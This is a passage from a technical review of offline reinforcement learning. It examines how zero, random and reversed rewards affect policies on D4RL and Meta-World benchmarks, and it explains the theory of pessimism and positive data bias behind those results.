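| AntMaze, 2 datasets | 25.6 | 48.6 | 55.0 |
| Meta-World, 5 tasks | 62.7 | 73.4 | 74.6 |

On these figures, the advantage of sequence models is as large as it was in 2023. But the locomotion and AntMaze labels are the crowdsourced ones that Yuan, Hao and colleagues published two years earlier. Their plain network, also used with IQL, averages 81.2 on the same six locomotion datasets, 20 points above the new Markovian baseline. It also scores higher than PrefMMT and about three points below PrefMoE. On the two mazes it averages 61.1, higher than all three. Hopper-medium-replay is again the extreme case, where the plain network scored 87.1 in 2024 and 27.5 in 2026.

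Comparisons across papers are rough because training schedules and numbers of runs differ, but they do show that a 20-point lead over a plain network is no larger than the differences between plain networks. The table by Yuan, Wang and colleagues has no wrong-reward control, so it is also unclear how much of any score depends on the labels.

Their tests with corrupted labels were less favourable to sequence models. They compared PrefMMT with an ensemble of three plain networks that filters out suspicious labels. With the crowd labels as collected, PrefMMT led by 77.4 to 67.3 in locomotion. When they flipped a further 30 per cent of the labels, its score dropped to 57.0 and the ensemble's to 59.8. PrefMMT also did worse as they drew the same number of labels from more people, from 10 up to 100. A flexible model can fit errors and disagreements in the labels as well as the history that matters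 to the judge.

The most controlled comparison in the paper varies the number of experts. With one expert, PrefMoE is exactly PrefMMT, so Yuan, Wang and colleagues could change the number while keeping the code, labels and settings the same. Going from one expert to four raised the locomotion average by 6.9 points. An equally direct test of the effect of history would vary only the window length of one transformer, down to a single step.

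## Experiments that replace the true reward with zero, random or reversed values

Most published comparisons of reward models don't include a control with a wrong reward. Two groups ran such controls on standard datasets. Shin and colleagues set the reward to zero or a constant to find out which benchmarks could test a preference method at all. Li and colleagues also tried random and reversed rewards, with more runs and different algorithms. Both found that the reward made little difference on some datasets but mattered a great deal on others. They also show that changing the algorithm can move a dataset from one category to the other.

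### Zero and average rewards

Shin, Brown and Dragan reported the first of these experiments in a 2021 workshop paper, *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning*, and the 2023 journal version reprints the same scores. In imitation learning, Freire and colleagues had already found in 2020 that a reward of +1 or −1 at every step was often enough to reproduce the demonstrated behaviour.

Shin and colleagues trained AWR on each of 17 D4RL datasets with the true reward, with every reward replaced by the dataset's average, and with every reward set to zero. Each score is the mean raw return of three runs, without error bars. About half the rows appear here.

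| Dataset | True reward | Average reward | Zero reward | "Random" | Degradation, % |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 1,152.1 | 1,192.8 | 963.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 1,045.6 | 1,127.4 | 954.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| hopper-expert | 571.7 | 617.2 | 427.6 | 18.3 | 0.0 |
| halfcheetah-random | 11.0 | −49.4 | −48.3 | −285.8 | 20.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 4,096.0 | 3,984.4 | 3,898.3 | −285.8 | 2.5 |
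| halfcheetah-expert | 467.8 | 511.1 | 493.1 | −285.8 | 0.0 |
| maze2d-medium | 134.6 | 30.5 | 34.5 | 44.8 | 86.3 |
| maze2d-umaze | 104.4 | 56.5 | 55.0 | 49.5 | 87.3 |

On hopper-medium, compared with training on the true reward, AWR scored slightly higher with the constant and only 16 per cent lower with zero. On maze2d-medium, either replacement cut its score by about three-quarters. The ball in the maze recordings travels to randomly chosen places, so copying them does not teach a policy to head for the goal.

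The last column condenses each row into one number. Write $G$ for the score with the true reward and $A$, $Z$ and $U$ for the average, zero and "random" columns. The degradation percentage is

$$100\times\frac{\max\big(G-\max(A,Z,U),\,0\big)}{G-\min(A,Z,U)} .$$

The numerator is the true reward's score minus the best trivial alternative's score, and the denominator is the true reward's score minus the worst alternative's score. For maze2d-umaze, this gives (104.4 − 56.5) / (104.4 − 49.5) = 47.9 / 54.9, or 87 per cent. Twelve of the 17 datasets are below 20 per cent, the threshold that Shin and colleagues used to choose tasks for their own preference experiments.

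In 2021, Shin and colleagues divided by the size of $G$ instead and used a threshold of 25 per cent. Their formula gives 45.9 per cent for maze2d-umaze and 539.1 per cent for halfcheetah-random, where $G$ is only 11.0. The same five datasets qualified under both formulas, but halfcheetah-random only just met the new threshold, at 20.0 per cent, and kitchen-complete only just met the old one, at 25.0 per cent.

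### Problems with the AWR table

The "random" column almost certainly gives the score of a policy that acts at random, not one trained on random rewards. The score is −285.8 for all five halfcheetah datasets and 18.3 for all five hopper datasets, and it is the same for all four algorithms that Shin and colleagues tested. Training on random rewards would have given a different number each time. In their appendix, they also compare the other columns with "a purely random policy". Li and colleagues describe the experiment as showing that AWR can learn well from random or zero rewards, but the table supports this only for zero rewards.

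A more serious problem is that AWR often failed even with the true reward. It earned 4,096 on halfcheetah-medium but only 468 on halfcheetah-expert, although the expert dataset records far better behaviour. On hopper-expert it earned 572, or about 18 on D4RL's normalised scale, while Li and colleagues got 110.6 with behaviour cloning on a dataset of the same name. Zero degradation in these cases means only that AWR did badly with every reward. Shin and colleagues' AWR scores do not support their conclusion that a trivial reward often leads to expert performance on expert data.

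The appendix also reports scores for BEAR, an algorithm that keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour. On halfcheetah-expert, it scored 11,329 with the true reward, 11,269 with the average reward and 10,628 with zero reward. BCQ, which works on a similar principle, scored between 10,906 and 11,147 on halfcheetah-medium-expert with the same three rewards.

The Kitchen rows are hard to use. The table rounds scores to one decimal, and kitchen-complete and kitchen-partial have the same three scores (0.3, 0.2 and 0.3), yet the table lists a degradation of 25.0 for the first and 0.0 for the second. On kitchen-mixed, the average reward scored 0.5 and the true reward 0.3, so the formula must give a degradation of zero, but the table lists 16.7.

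The average reward also carries some information. As Shin and colleagues point out, if some recordings end early, a constant reward makes the return depend on how long each one lasted. With a reward of 1 per step and $\gamma=0.99$, an action followed by 500 more steps has a return of 99.3, and one followed by 50 more steps has 39.5. AWR therefore copies the first more strongly, and the hopper learns to avoid whatever came before a fall. The scores are consistent with this, since the average reward beat zero on all five hopper datasets but on only three of the five halfcheetah datasets, where every recording lasts 1,000 steps. Zero is the cleaner control for AWR because it turns the algorithm into behaviour cloning.

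The choice of algorithm matters more than any of this. On halfcheetah-medium-replay, CQL earned 5,603 with the true reward, 1,145 with the average and −512 with zero. The appendix tables still use the 2021 formula, so their percentages are not comparable with those for AWR. By the 2023 formula, CQL's degradation on this dataset is 73 per cent, against 4.6 for AWR. With CQL, hopper-random (48 per cent) and hopper-medium-replay (21 per cent) would also exceed the threshold, though AWR's degradation was 0.0 on both. BEAR, by contrast, understates the need for a reward on maze2d-medium. It scored 18.6 with the true reward, less than the random policy's 44.8, so its degradation is zero, although the other three algorithms clearly need a reward there.

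CQL's two trivial-reward scores on halfcheetah-medium-replay differ by more than 1,600 points. Adding a constant to the reward should not change which policy is best when all episodes have the same length, so the difference must come from noise across three training runs or from the way the networks train. Either would make a single row of these tables weak evidence.

### Random and reversed rewards

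Li and colleagues trained about 16,000 policies, which took more than 80,000 hours of computing on rented GPU machines. They used three wrong rewards: zero at every step, a random number between 0 and 1 drawn separately for each step, and the true reward with its sign reversed. Reversing the sign is actively misleading because it rewards the robot for going backwards.

The experiments used ATAC, PSPI, IQL, CQL and the decision transformer. PSPI is closely related to ATAC, and its critic gives the current policy the lowest value consistent with the data. The decision transformer learns to predict the recorded action from the last 20 steps and the return still to come, without estimating values. At test time, it receives a high target return as input.

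For each dataset and each reward, Li and colleagues tried up to four settings of every algorithm except the decision transformer, kept the one with the best true return in the simulator, and then trained ten new policies with it. So the wrong-reward policies had some help from the true reward. The scores show what an algorithm can reach when its training data carries no reward information, but it may do worse in practice, because someone without a reward function could not choose the settings this way. Each setting also had only two trial runs, so the trial averages could be unreliable. PSPI with random rewards on hopper-medium-expert averaged 101.1 in the trials and 58.8 in the final runs.

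The results for ATAC, in D4RL's normalised scores, are as follows.

| Dataset | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | True | Zero | Random | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-random | 1.2 | 3.6 | 5.6 | 22.6 | 18.4 | 30.5 |
| hopper-medium | 44.3 | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 15.0 | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 64.8 | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
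| hopper-expert | 108.5 | 110.6 | 111.1 | 110.9 | 110.7 | 110.9 |
| walker2d-medium | 62.0 | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 14.8 | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 82.7 | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-expert | 107.1 | 108.3 | 110.2 | 108.0 | 107.1 | 107.8 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 40.7 | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
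| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 27.2 | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 64.4 | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |
| halfcheetah-expert | 88.1 | 92.9 | 94.0 | 92.4 | 92.4 | 93.1 |

On hopper-medium, training with any of the three wrong rewards (zero, random or reversed) scores higher than training with the true one. All three score about 40 points above behaviour cloning, so copying the data cannot explain the result. On walker2d-medium, the wrong rewards lower the score by 10 to 14 points but still beat behaviour cloning. On expert data, the choice of reward makes no visible difference because the data contains little besides expert behaviour.

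On the medium-replay data, by contrast, wrong rewards lower ATAC's score by 24 to 53 points on hopper and 18 to 43 on walker2d, with the reversed reward worst on both. These policies still score far above behaviour cloning, so a score of 65 on either dataset doesn't prove that ATAC learned anything from its reward. On halfcheetah, policies trained with wrong rewards roughly match behaviour cloning at best, and on halfcheetah-medium-expert they score more than 20 points below it. Li and colleagues attribute the pattern to pessimism combined with how the data was recorded.

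Some of the hopper scores can be earned by standing still. The hopper's true reward is 1 for each step it stays up, plus its forward speed, minus a small penalty for effort. On hopper-medium-replay with reversed rewards, every PSPI run lasted the full 1,000 steps and the average score was 31.0, which is a return of about 989. That is almost exactly the bonus for staying up, so on average the robot went nowhere, and standing still is worth about 31 points. ATAC's 30.5 on hopper-random with a reversed reward reflects the same behaviour, even though it is more than five times the score with the true reward. The 94.0 on hopper-medium does reflect hopping, because it equals a return of about 3 per step, of which only 1 is for staying up.

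The other algorithms behaved differently from ATAC and from each other. With zero reward on hopper-medium-replay, PSPI scored 32.4, IQL 16.5, CQL 1.9 and the decision transformer 60.7. The decision transformer's scores barely changed with the reward on most datasets, and on walker2d-medium-expert they stayed between 108.4 and 108.5 with all four rewards. Its score of 60.7 is odd because with zero reward it can only copy the data, and plain behaviour cloning scored 26.7 on the same dataset. Its 20 steps of context may help it copy more consistently. Either way, the score of behaviour cloning with one particular network is not an upper limit on what copying can achieve.

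On halfcheetah-medium-expert, the dataset where ATAC lost half its score, CQL scored higher with zero reward (81.2) than with the true reward (75.2). The reversed reward lowered its score to 42.4.

### Recordings without the falls

Besides changing the reward, Li and colleagues deleted the terminal transitions, the steps on which the robot falls and the recording ends, from all the wrong-reward datasets for hopper and walker2d. They reasoned that if the data contained the fall as a valid final state, a policy could stay within the data by falling over. They had to remove the whole step, not just its end marker, because D4RL stores a placeholder where the next state should be.

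The true-reward runs kept the falls in the data, so the comparison changes both the reward and the data. To separate the two effects, Li and colleagues also trained with the true reward on data without the falls.

| Algorithm | Dataset | True, with falls | True, without falls | Zero, without falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | hopper-medium-replay | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 |
| PSPI | hopper-medium-replay | 101.4 | 99.1 | 32.4 |
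| IQL | hopper-medium-replay | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 |
| CQL | hopper-medium-replay | 79.7 | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| ATAC | walker2d-medium-expert | 105.9 | 108.9 | 96.8 |
| PSPI | walker2d-medium-expert | 110.0 | 111.7 | 80.6 |
| IQL | walker2d-medium-expert | 111.0 | 28.0 | 106.2 |
| CQL | walker2d-medium-expert | 109.3 | −0.2 | 0.8 |

Deleting the falls hardly matters for ATAC and PSPI here, so the drop in the last column is the effect of the reward. IQL and CQL perform very poorly without the falls even when the reward is correct. Li and colleagues suspect that the algorithms' value estimates become unstable when no recording has an end. CQL's failure with wrong rewards on walker2d is therefore almost no evidence about the effect of wrong rewards. Shin and colleagues, who do not report deleting anything, got a return of 2,093 from CQL on hopper-expert with zero reward, which is about 65 on the normalised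 scale. The corresponding score in Li and colleagues' experiment is 0.7.

Behaviour cloning can stand in for a zero-reward run of IQL when nobody has made one. If every reward is zero, the only consistent value estimate is zero everywhere, whether or not the recordings have ends, so IQL becomes behaviour cloning for the same reason as AWR. The measurements roughly agree, with zero-reward IQL scoring within six points of behaviour cloning on 12 of the 15 datasets. The largest exception is hopper-expert, where IQL scores 66.7 against 110.6 for behaviour cloning, presumably because errors in the value network disturb the weights. This substitution doesn't work for random or reversed rewards.

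### Success rates on Meta-World

Li and colleagues repeated the experiment on 15 Meta-World tasks, testing each policy on 50 goals that were not in the data. Averaged over the tasks, the success rates in per cent are:

| Algorithm | True | Zero | Reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 73 | 72 | 71 |
| PSPI | 73 | 70 | 70 |
| IQL | 69 | 70 | 56 |
| CQL | 48 | 43 | 42 |
| Decision transformer | 59 | 59 | 60 |

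Behaviour cloning averages 71 per cent, so on this data the true reward gives none of the five algorithms more than a slight advantage over copying. Reversing the reward seriously harms only IQL. Results vary more on individual tasks. ATAC inserted a peg 92 per cent of the time with the reversed reward and 82 per cent with the true one, while behaviour cloning succeeded 58 per cent of the time. On a task called hand-insert, ATAC succeeded 80 per cent of the time with the true reward and 36 per cent with zero reward.

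These numbers depend on a change to the environment. The standard version runs for 500 steps whether or not the arm succeeds. Li and colleagues ended each run at success and marked the last state as terminal, so successes differ from failures even without rewards. They say that recordings from the unmodified environment would not in general have the same helpful bias. The reward may therefore matter more in preference papers that record their own Meta-World data in the standard way, but checking this would require separate controls on those data.

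### The estimated positive bias of a dataset

Li and colleagues propose to measure how far a dataset makes up for a wrong reward. Let $J_{\text{zero}}$, $J_{\text{rand}}$ and $J_{\text{neg}}$ be the true returns of policies trained with the three wrong rewards, and let $\hat J^\star$ be an estimate of the best possible return. The index is

$$\text{estimated positive bias}=\frac{\hat J^\star}{\max\{\hat J^\star-\min(J_{\text{zero}},J_{\text{rand}},J_{\text{neg}}),\,0\}} .$$

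Suppose the best possible score is 100 on the normalised scale. ATAC's worst wrong-reward score on hopper-medium is 91.5, so the index is 100/(100 − 91.5), or 11.8. On hopper-medium-replay, the worst score is 48.1 and the index is 1.9. The index is infinite when even the worst wrong reward produces the best possible score, as on hopper-expert and walker2d-expert, and it is 1 when the worst score is zero.

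The index depends on both the dataset and the algorithm. For IQL on hopper-medium, the worst wrong-reward score is 53.1, which gives an index of 2.1 instead of 11.8. The index also does not measure how much a reward function would help, because its formula does not include the score with the true reward. ATAC's index is 1.7 on both halfcheetah-medium and halfcheetah-medium-expert. Using the true reward instead of zero adds 45 points on halfcheetah-medium-expert but only 8 on halfcheetah-medium, so a preference method has little to gain on halfcheetah-medium however well it learns.

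The degradation percentage does capture this difference. With a random policy scored as 0, it is 16 per cent for ATAC's zero-reward scores on halfcheetah-medium and 49 per cent on halfcheetah-medium-expert. On hopper-medium-replay it is 35 per cent, where Shin and colleagues got 0.0 with AWR. Neither statistic accounts for uncertainty in the scores used to calculate it, and the plain wrong-reward scores are more useful than either for judging a preference experiment.

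### Wrong-reward scores beside preference-learning scores

Shin and colleagues also trained AWR on rewards learned from a scripted teacher's preferences, using the datasets from their first experiment. They scaled the scores so that a random policy scores 0 and training on the true reward scores 100. The zero and average columns below show their earlier results on the same scale. The last two columns show results for pairs of segments drawn at random and for pairs on which several reward models disagreed.

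| Dataset | Zero | Average | Preferences, random pairs | Preferences, chosen pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 83.4 | 103.6 | 90.4 | 93.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 91.1 | 108.0 | 97.8 | 98.4 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 94.1 | 98.8 | 81.2 | 81.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium | 95.5 | 97.5 | 102.2 | 103.0 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 93.0 | 95.4 | 98.8 | 100.0 |
| maze2d-umaze | 10.0 | 12.8 | 78.2 | 93.5 |
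| maze2d-medium | −11.5 | −15.9 | 71.6 | 86.4 |

On hopper-medium-replay, a constant reward did better than the learned reward, which reached 98 per cent of the true reward's performance. Without the table's first two columns, that 98 per cent would look like a success for preference learning. The learned rewards scored below the average reward on all three hopper datasets and only a few points above it on halfcheetah. In the mazes, nearly all of the performance depended on the labels. This is the cleanest comparison of its kind because one group ran every column with the same algorithm and data, although three runs per score leave room for noise.

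Most later preference papers use IQL, and for IQL we have to compare scores from different papers. The next table shows Li and colleagues' scores beside those that Kim and colleagues reported with human labels.

| Dataset | Behaviour cloning | IQL, zero | IQL, random | IQL, reversed | Markovian, human labels | Transformer, human labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 11.6 | 84.5 |
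| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 52.8 | 60.5 | 94.5 | 57.8 | 69.0 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 15.5 | 3.2 | 0.2 | 72.1 | 71.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 106.2 | 71.5 | 70.7 | 108.3 | 110.1 |

The two groups used different implementations and set-ups. Li and colleagues deleted the falls, tuned IQL for each dataset and reward, and tested each policy on 50 runs. Kim and colleagues used IQL's published settings, tested each policy on 10 runs, and do not mention any deletion. Even with the true reward, Li and colleagues got 109.2 on hopper-medium-expert while Kim and colleagues got 73.6, so gaps of ten or twenty points between the two halves of the table mean little.

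On walker2d-medium-expert, IQL scores 106.2 with a reward of zero and 108.3 and 110.1 with the learned rewards, so the preference labels add little. This answers the question left open by Kim and colleagues' near-identical scores on this dataset. Random and reversed rewards lower the score to about 71, so the choice of reward still matters, but IQL can score well without any information from the labels. A reward model that learned nothing and output zero at every step would score almost as well as the learned rewards.

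The results on Hopper-medium-expert are too noisy to be conclusive. The transformer scored 16 points higher than the zero reward, but its eight runs have a standard deviation of 33.9, so the standard error of its mean is about 12. With scripted labels, the transformer scored 39.1, below the zero reward. The reversed reward scored 94.5, the highest of the wrong rewards and higher than both learned rewards. Hejna and Sadigh's tuned plain network later reached 103.0 with the same human labels, which suggests that the labels can help on this dataset.

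On medium-replay data, the preference labels clearly helped. For walker2d, both learned rewards score above 70, while a zero reward and behaviour cloning both score below 20. For hopper, the transformer scores 84.5, far above any IQL score with a wrong reward. The plain network scores 11.6, about what IQL gets from a reward with no information, so it had probably not learned a usable reward in most of its runs. The plain network of Yuan, Wang and colleagues scored 27.5 on this dataset in 2026, almost exactly the same as behaviour cloning. Beating such a baseline therefore only shows that a sequence model does better than a method with no visible benefit from its labels.

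This favourable result for medium-replay data holds only for IQL. ATAC reached 67.2 on walker2d-medium-replay with a reward of zero, close to the scores IQL gets from human labels. If a preference method used ATAC and scored 70 on this dataset, that would not be evidence of preference learning, so the control has to use the same algorithm as the method being tested.

There are no comparable experiments on AntMaze or Robomimic. Neither Shin and colleagues nor Li and colleagues tested them, and Kim and colleagues reported results on both but ran no wrong-reward control. Behaviour cloning gives a rough idea of how IQL would perform with a zero reward. It scored 0 on a medium ant maze in the original D4RL results, so the scores of 65 and 70 that Kim and colleagues' transformer achieved on such mazes probably reflect the labels. On Robomimic's can task, Mandlekar and colleagues' behaviour cloning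 had already scored higher than every learned reward, so the scores there may depend little on the labels.

Some recent work includes this control. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) reports two reference scores for every offline task, one from IQL with the true reward and one from IQL with all rewards set to zero. On most of its tasks, the learned rewards score between these two, so the gap shows how much difference the labels can make on a dataset.

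## Why offline learning can succeed with the wrong reward

When the recordings are good, a policy trained with a reward of zero can do well by copying them. Pessimistic algorithms can do better than copying because they steer the policy away from anything the recordings do not show, and some datasets contain few long stretches of bad behaviour. Li and colleagues call this tendency to stay close to the data the survival instinct, and they proved a theorem about when it leads to a good policy.

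### Copying when the reward is zero

AWR, the algorithm in Shin and colleagues' first experiments, chooses the policy that maximises

$$\sum_{(s,a)\in D} e^{A(s,a)/\beta}\,\log\pi(a|s),$$

where $D$ is the set of recorded steps and $A(s,a)$ is the advantage. If every reward is zero, the returns and the values fitted to them are zero too, so each weight is $e^0=1$ whatever the value of $\beta$. What remains is the sum of $\log\pi(a|s)$ over the recorded steps, which is the objective of behaviour cloning.

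The same holds for IQL, except that it magnifies small errors in the value network. Li and colleagues' zero-reward run on hopper-expert scored far below cloning. In that run, IQL multiplied the advantage by 3 before taking the exponential, so an error of 0.5 in the advantage would have multiplied an action's weight by $e^{1.5}$, or about 4.5.

A policy trained on expert recordings can score well just by copying them. *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* runs zero-reward controls on the grounds that offline algorithms largely ignore the reward on expert-only data and act like behaviour cloning.

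Copying does not explain what ATAC does on weaker data. The table gives the average number of steps before a run ends, up to a limit of 1,000.

| Dataset | Recordings | Behaviour cloning | IQL, zero | ATAC, zero | ATAC, reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 457.2 | 540.5 | 538.7 | 999.7 | 997.6 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 197.0 | 345.4 | 222.5 | 904.5 | 909.6 |
| walker2d-medium | 839.6 | 895.3 | 831.1 | 999.7 | 999.8 |
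| walker2d-medium-replay | 276.3 | 312.7 | 313.5 | 967.8 | 817.4 |

A policy that copies the hopper-medium dataset falls after about 540 steps, and so does one trained by IQL with a reward of zero. A policy trained by ATAC, also with a reward of zero, almost never falls. None of these rewards encourages the robot to stay up, and the reversed reward penalises it for doing so.

### Pessimism as a constraint

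Pessimism can take the form of an explicit penalty. *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the version in pessimistic value iteration (PEVI), an algorithm by Jin, Yang and Wang for problems small enough to store in a table. PEVI estimates the reward $\hat r$ and the transition probabilities $\hat P$ from the data and computes

$$\hat Q(s,a)=\hat r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}\hat P(s'|s,a)\,\hat V(s')-\Gamma(s,a),$$

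where the penalty $\Gamma$ grows with the uncertainty of the estimates. In Li and colleagues' use of it, $\Gamma$ is proportional to $1/\sqrt{n(s,a)}$, where $n$ counts how often the pair occurs in the data. An action recorded once therefore gets ten times the penalty of an action recorded a hundred times.

*Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (2025) shows that a pessimistic algorithm can compete with any policy that the data covers well, even if the data covers other policies badly. But this guarantee applies to the reward in the dataset. If someone reverses that reward, the learned policy should be about as good at the reversed task as any policy the data covers well, which seems to imply that it will fail at the original task.

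Li and colleagues resolve this by looking at which policies remain possible. Write $\tilde r$ for the reward in the dataset, right or wrong, and $\mu$ for the distribution of recorded state-action pairs. Let $c_\mu(s,a)$ be 1 if the pair lies outside the data support and 0 otherwise. For any function $f$, let $V_f^\pi$ be the expected discounted sum of $f$ when policy $\pi$ runs from the usual starting states. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic algorithm approximately solves

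$$\max_\pi V_{\tilde r}^{\pi}\quad\text{subject to}\quad V_{c_\mu}^{\pi}\le 0 .$$

The algorithm maximises the reward it is given among policies that stay within the data. This constraint is implicit and follows from the low values that pessimism assigns outside the data's support.

A pessimistic algorithm is constrained over the whole run, unlike a cloned policy, which picks a recorded action in each state and can therefore reach a state where the recording stopped. The pessimistic algorithm gives that state a low value, works backwards from it, and avoids the steps leading up to it.

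In a small grid world, an agent has to reach a key (reward +1) without touching lava (reward −1). Recordings ended if the agent touched lava and otherwise ran until the time limit. An agent that reached the key could stay on it forever. PEVI starts with pessimistic values, so it assigns the lowest possible return to any recording shorter than a full episode. Li and colleagues trained it with zero, random and reversed rewards, and each time got the same policy, which reaches the key. Behaviour cloning failed on the same data because it copied the bad moves along with the good ones.

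### Positive data bias

The constraint helps only if the policies that satisfy it are good ones. Li and colleagues turn this into a definition. Take a set $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ of possible wrong rewards. For each $\tilde r$ in it, let $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)$ contain the policies that come within $\delta$ of the best value in the constrained problem and violate the constraint by at most $\delta$. With $r$ the true reward and $\pi^*$ the best policy for it, the data distribution is $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased if

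$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\pi}\le\epsilon+O(\delta)\quad\text{for every }\tilde r\in\tilde{\mathcal R},\ \pi\in\Pi_{\tilde r}(\delta)\text{ and }\delta\ge 0 .$$

$\epsilon$ bounds how much true reward a policy can lose by optimizing a wrong reward while staying within the data. If $\epsilon=0$, the bias is infinite and every reward in the set leads to an optimal policy. If the set contains the reversed true reward, $\epsilon$ must be at least as large as the loss from the worst behaviour that can continue indefinitely without leaving the data.

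The theorem then rests on four conditions:

- The data covers the best policy. Formally, the ratio $d^{\pi^*}(s,a)/\mu(s,a)$ is bounded, where $d^{\pi^*}$ is the distribution of states and actions that the best policy visits.
- All rewards in $\tilde{\mathcal R}$ lie between −1 and 1, and the data is $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased for them.
- Breaking the constraint slightly brings only a slight gain. Allowing a violation of $\delta$ raises the best achievable value of $\tilde r$ by at most $\kappa(\delta)$, which goes to zero with $\delta$. The data must also cover the solution of the constrained problem.
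- The algorithm is pessimistic enough, in a sense that the proof makes precise.

Under these conditions the learned policy $\hat\pi$ satisfies, with high probability,

$$V_r^{\pi^*}-V_r^{\hat\pi}\le\epsilon+O(\iota),\qquad (1-\gamma)\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(\hat\pi\text{ has left the data by step }t)\le\iota,$$

where $\iota$ is $\delta+\kappa(\delta)$ plus a term that vanishes as the dataset grows. The left inequality says that the policy is nearly optimal for a reward it never received. The right one says that it rarely leaves the data.

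The proof depends on a property called admissibility. An algorithm is $R$-admissible if its policy does nearly as well as any well-covered policy under every reward function that agrees with $\tilde r$ on the data and takes values between $-R$ and 1 elsewhere. One such function is $\tilde r-\lambda c_\mu$, which subtracts a penalty of $\lambda$ for each step outside the data. A policy that often left the data would do much worse under this reward than policies that stay inside, so an admissible algorithm cannot have produced it. The penalty has no effect inside the data, so the learned policy must also be nearly the best for $\tilde r$ among policies that stay inside. It therefore belongs to $\Pi_{\tilde r}(\iota)$, and positive bias limits how much true reward it can lose.

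Li and colleagues prove admissibility for ATAC, PSPI and seven other algorithms, several of which learn a model of the environment. For tasks with a fixed horizon of $H$ steps, they calculate that a penalty of $2H+1$ is enough, or 2,001 for a 1,000-step run. This assumes that a policy that ever leaves the data spends at least one step outside it on average, which is true when the same action in the same state always has the same result. If an attractive action has a one per cent chance of taking the robot outside the data, the expected penalty is a hundredth as large, and $\lambda$ may have to be a hundred times higher.

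They call the result double robustness, meaning that offline learning succeeds if either the reward is correct or the data is positively biased. A good score alone is not enough to tell which condition was met.

### Where the bias comes from

Expert recordings are the simplest source of positive bias. If the best policy made all the data and always takes the same action in a given state, a learner can stay within the support only by copying it, so the bias is infinite. A deterministic expert that falls slightly short of the best policy gives a finite but still large bias. The argument is weaker for an expert that acts randomly, because even an occasional terrible action is in the support, where a reversed reward can select it. Li and colleagues note that behaviour cloning can still do well on such data, because it copies the terrible action only as often as the expert took it.

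Offline learning can also succeed with the wrong reward because some recordings stop at a failure. A hopper recording ends when the robot falls, so longer recordings, in which it kept its balance, usually have higher returns. This pattern is called length bias. Li and colleagues plotted score against length for every recording in the D4RL locomotion data and found the two almost proportional on hopper-medium. The relation is weaker in the medium-replay data, where many policies survived in different ways, and absent from halfcheetah, where all recordings last 1,000 steps. They conclude that more varied data can hurt when the reward is poor, because a learner with a wrong reward then has more ways of surviving to choose from. This contradicts the usual advice to collect data that is as exploratory as possible.

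For a fixed horizon, they also argue that the data is $\frac1\epsilon$-positively biased if every full-length recording comes within $\epsilon$ of the best return. The argument is sound if a single policy made the recordings, but it can fail if the data mixes recordings from several policies. Suppose one recording earns 1 in its first half and 0 in its second, another earns 0 and then 1, and both pass through the same state in the middle. The best return is 2, and both recordings come within 1 of it. A policy that joins the two halves that earn 0 stays within the data's support and earns 0 in total. D4RL's medium-replay and medium-expert data are mixtures, so judging them by the returns of whole recordings may overstate their bias.

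Goal-reaching datasets can also have a length bias that favors success, even though successful runs are short. If the dataset marks success as a final state, the learner treats the robot as staying there forever, so a success counts as infinitely long. A failure stops at the time limit, and the dataset contains nothing beyond that point. Li and colleagues set up their Meta-World data this way. With random or reversed rewards, the failed recordings had much higher returns than the successful ones, since each extra step earned something. To outweigh this, the algorithm had to carry the low value at the end of a failure back through as many as 500 steps.

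### An example with running, standing and falling

The following numbers are invented for illustration. A robot earns a true reward of 0.5 for each step of running and 0.1 for each step of standing still. The discount factor is 0.9. Falling takes the robot outside the data, where the algorithm assigns a value of −10, equivalent to getting −1 at every step forever.

Running forever is worth $0.5/(1-0.9)=5$ under the true reward. Running for one step and then falling is worth $0.5+0.9\times(-10)=-8.5$. The other entries follow in the same way.

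| Reward in the dataset | Run forever | Stand forever | Run one step, then fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 5 | 1 | −8.5 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 | −9 |
| Reversed | −5 | −1 | −9.5 |

Falling is the worst choice in every row, even under the reversed reward, which penalises every step the robot stays up. Pessimism alone prevents the fall, because the penalty for leaving the data is larger than the total penalty for running forever.

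It does not determine whether the policy runs or stands. Both behaviours are safe, so the algorithm needs a reward to choose the better one. The zero reward gives both the same value, and the reversed reward gives standing −1 and running −5. A policy trained on the reversed reward stands still and earns a true value of 1 where 5 was possible, so $\epsilon$ for this dataset is 4.

If the recordings contain running and falls but no standing, the reversed reward can select only running. The policy is then optimal and $\epsilon$ is 0. This resembles the D4RL results, where reversed rewards still produced fast hopping on hopper-medium but made the robot stand in place on hopper-medium-replay.

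The example also shows how much pessimism is necessary. Suppose again that the data contain no standing, but the algorithm assigns a value of −4 outside the data instead of −10. With the reversed reward, running one step and falling is now worth $-0.5-3.6=-4.1$, which is higher than −5, so the policy falls. The value outside the data must be below −5 to prevent this.

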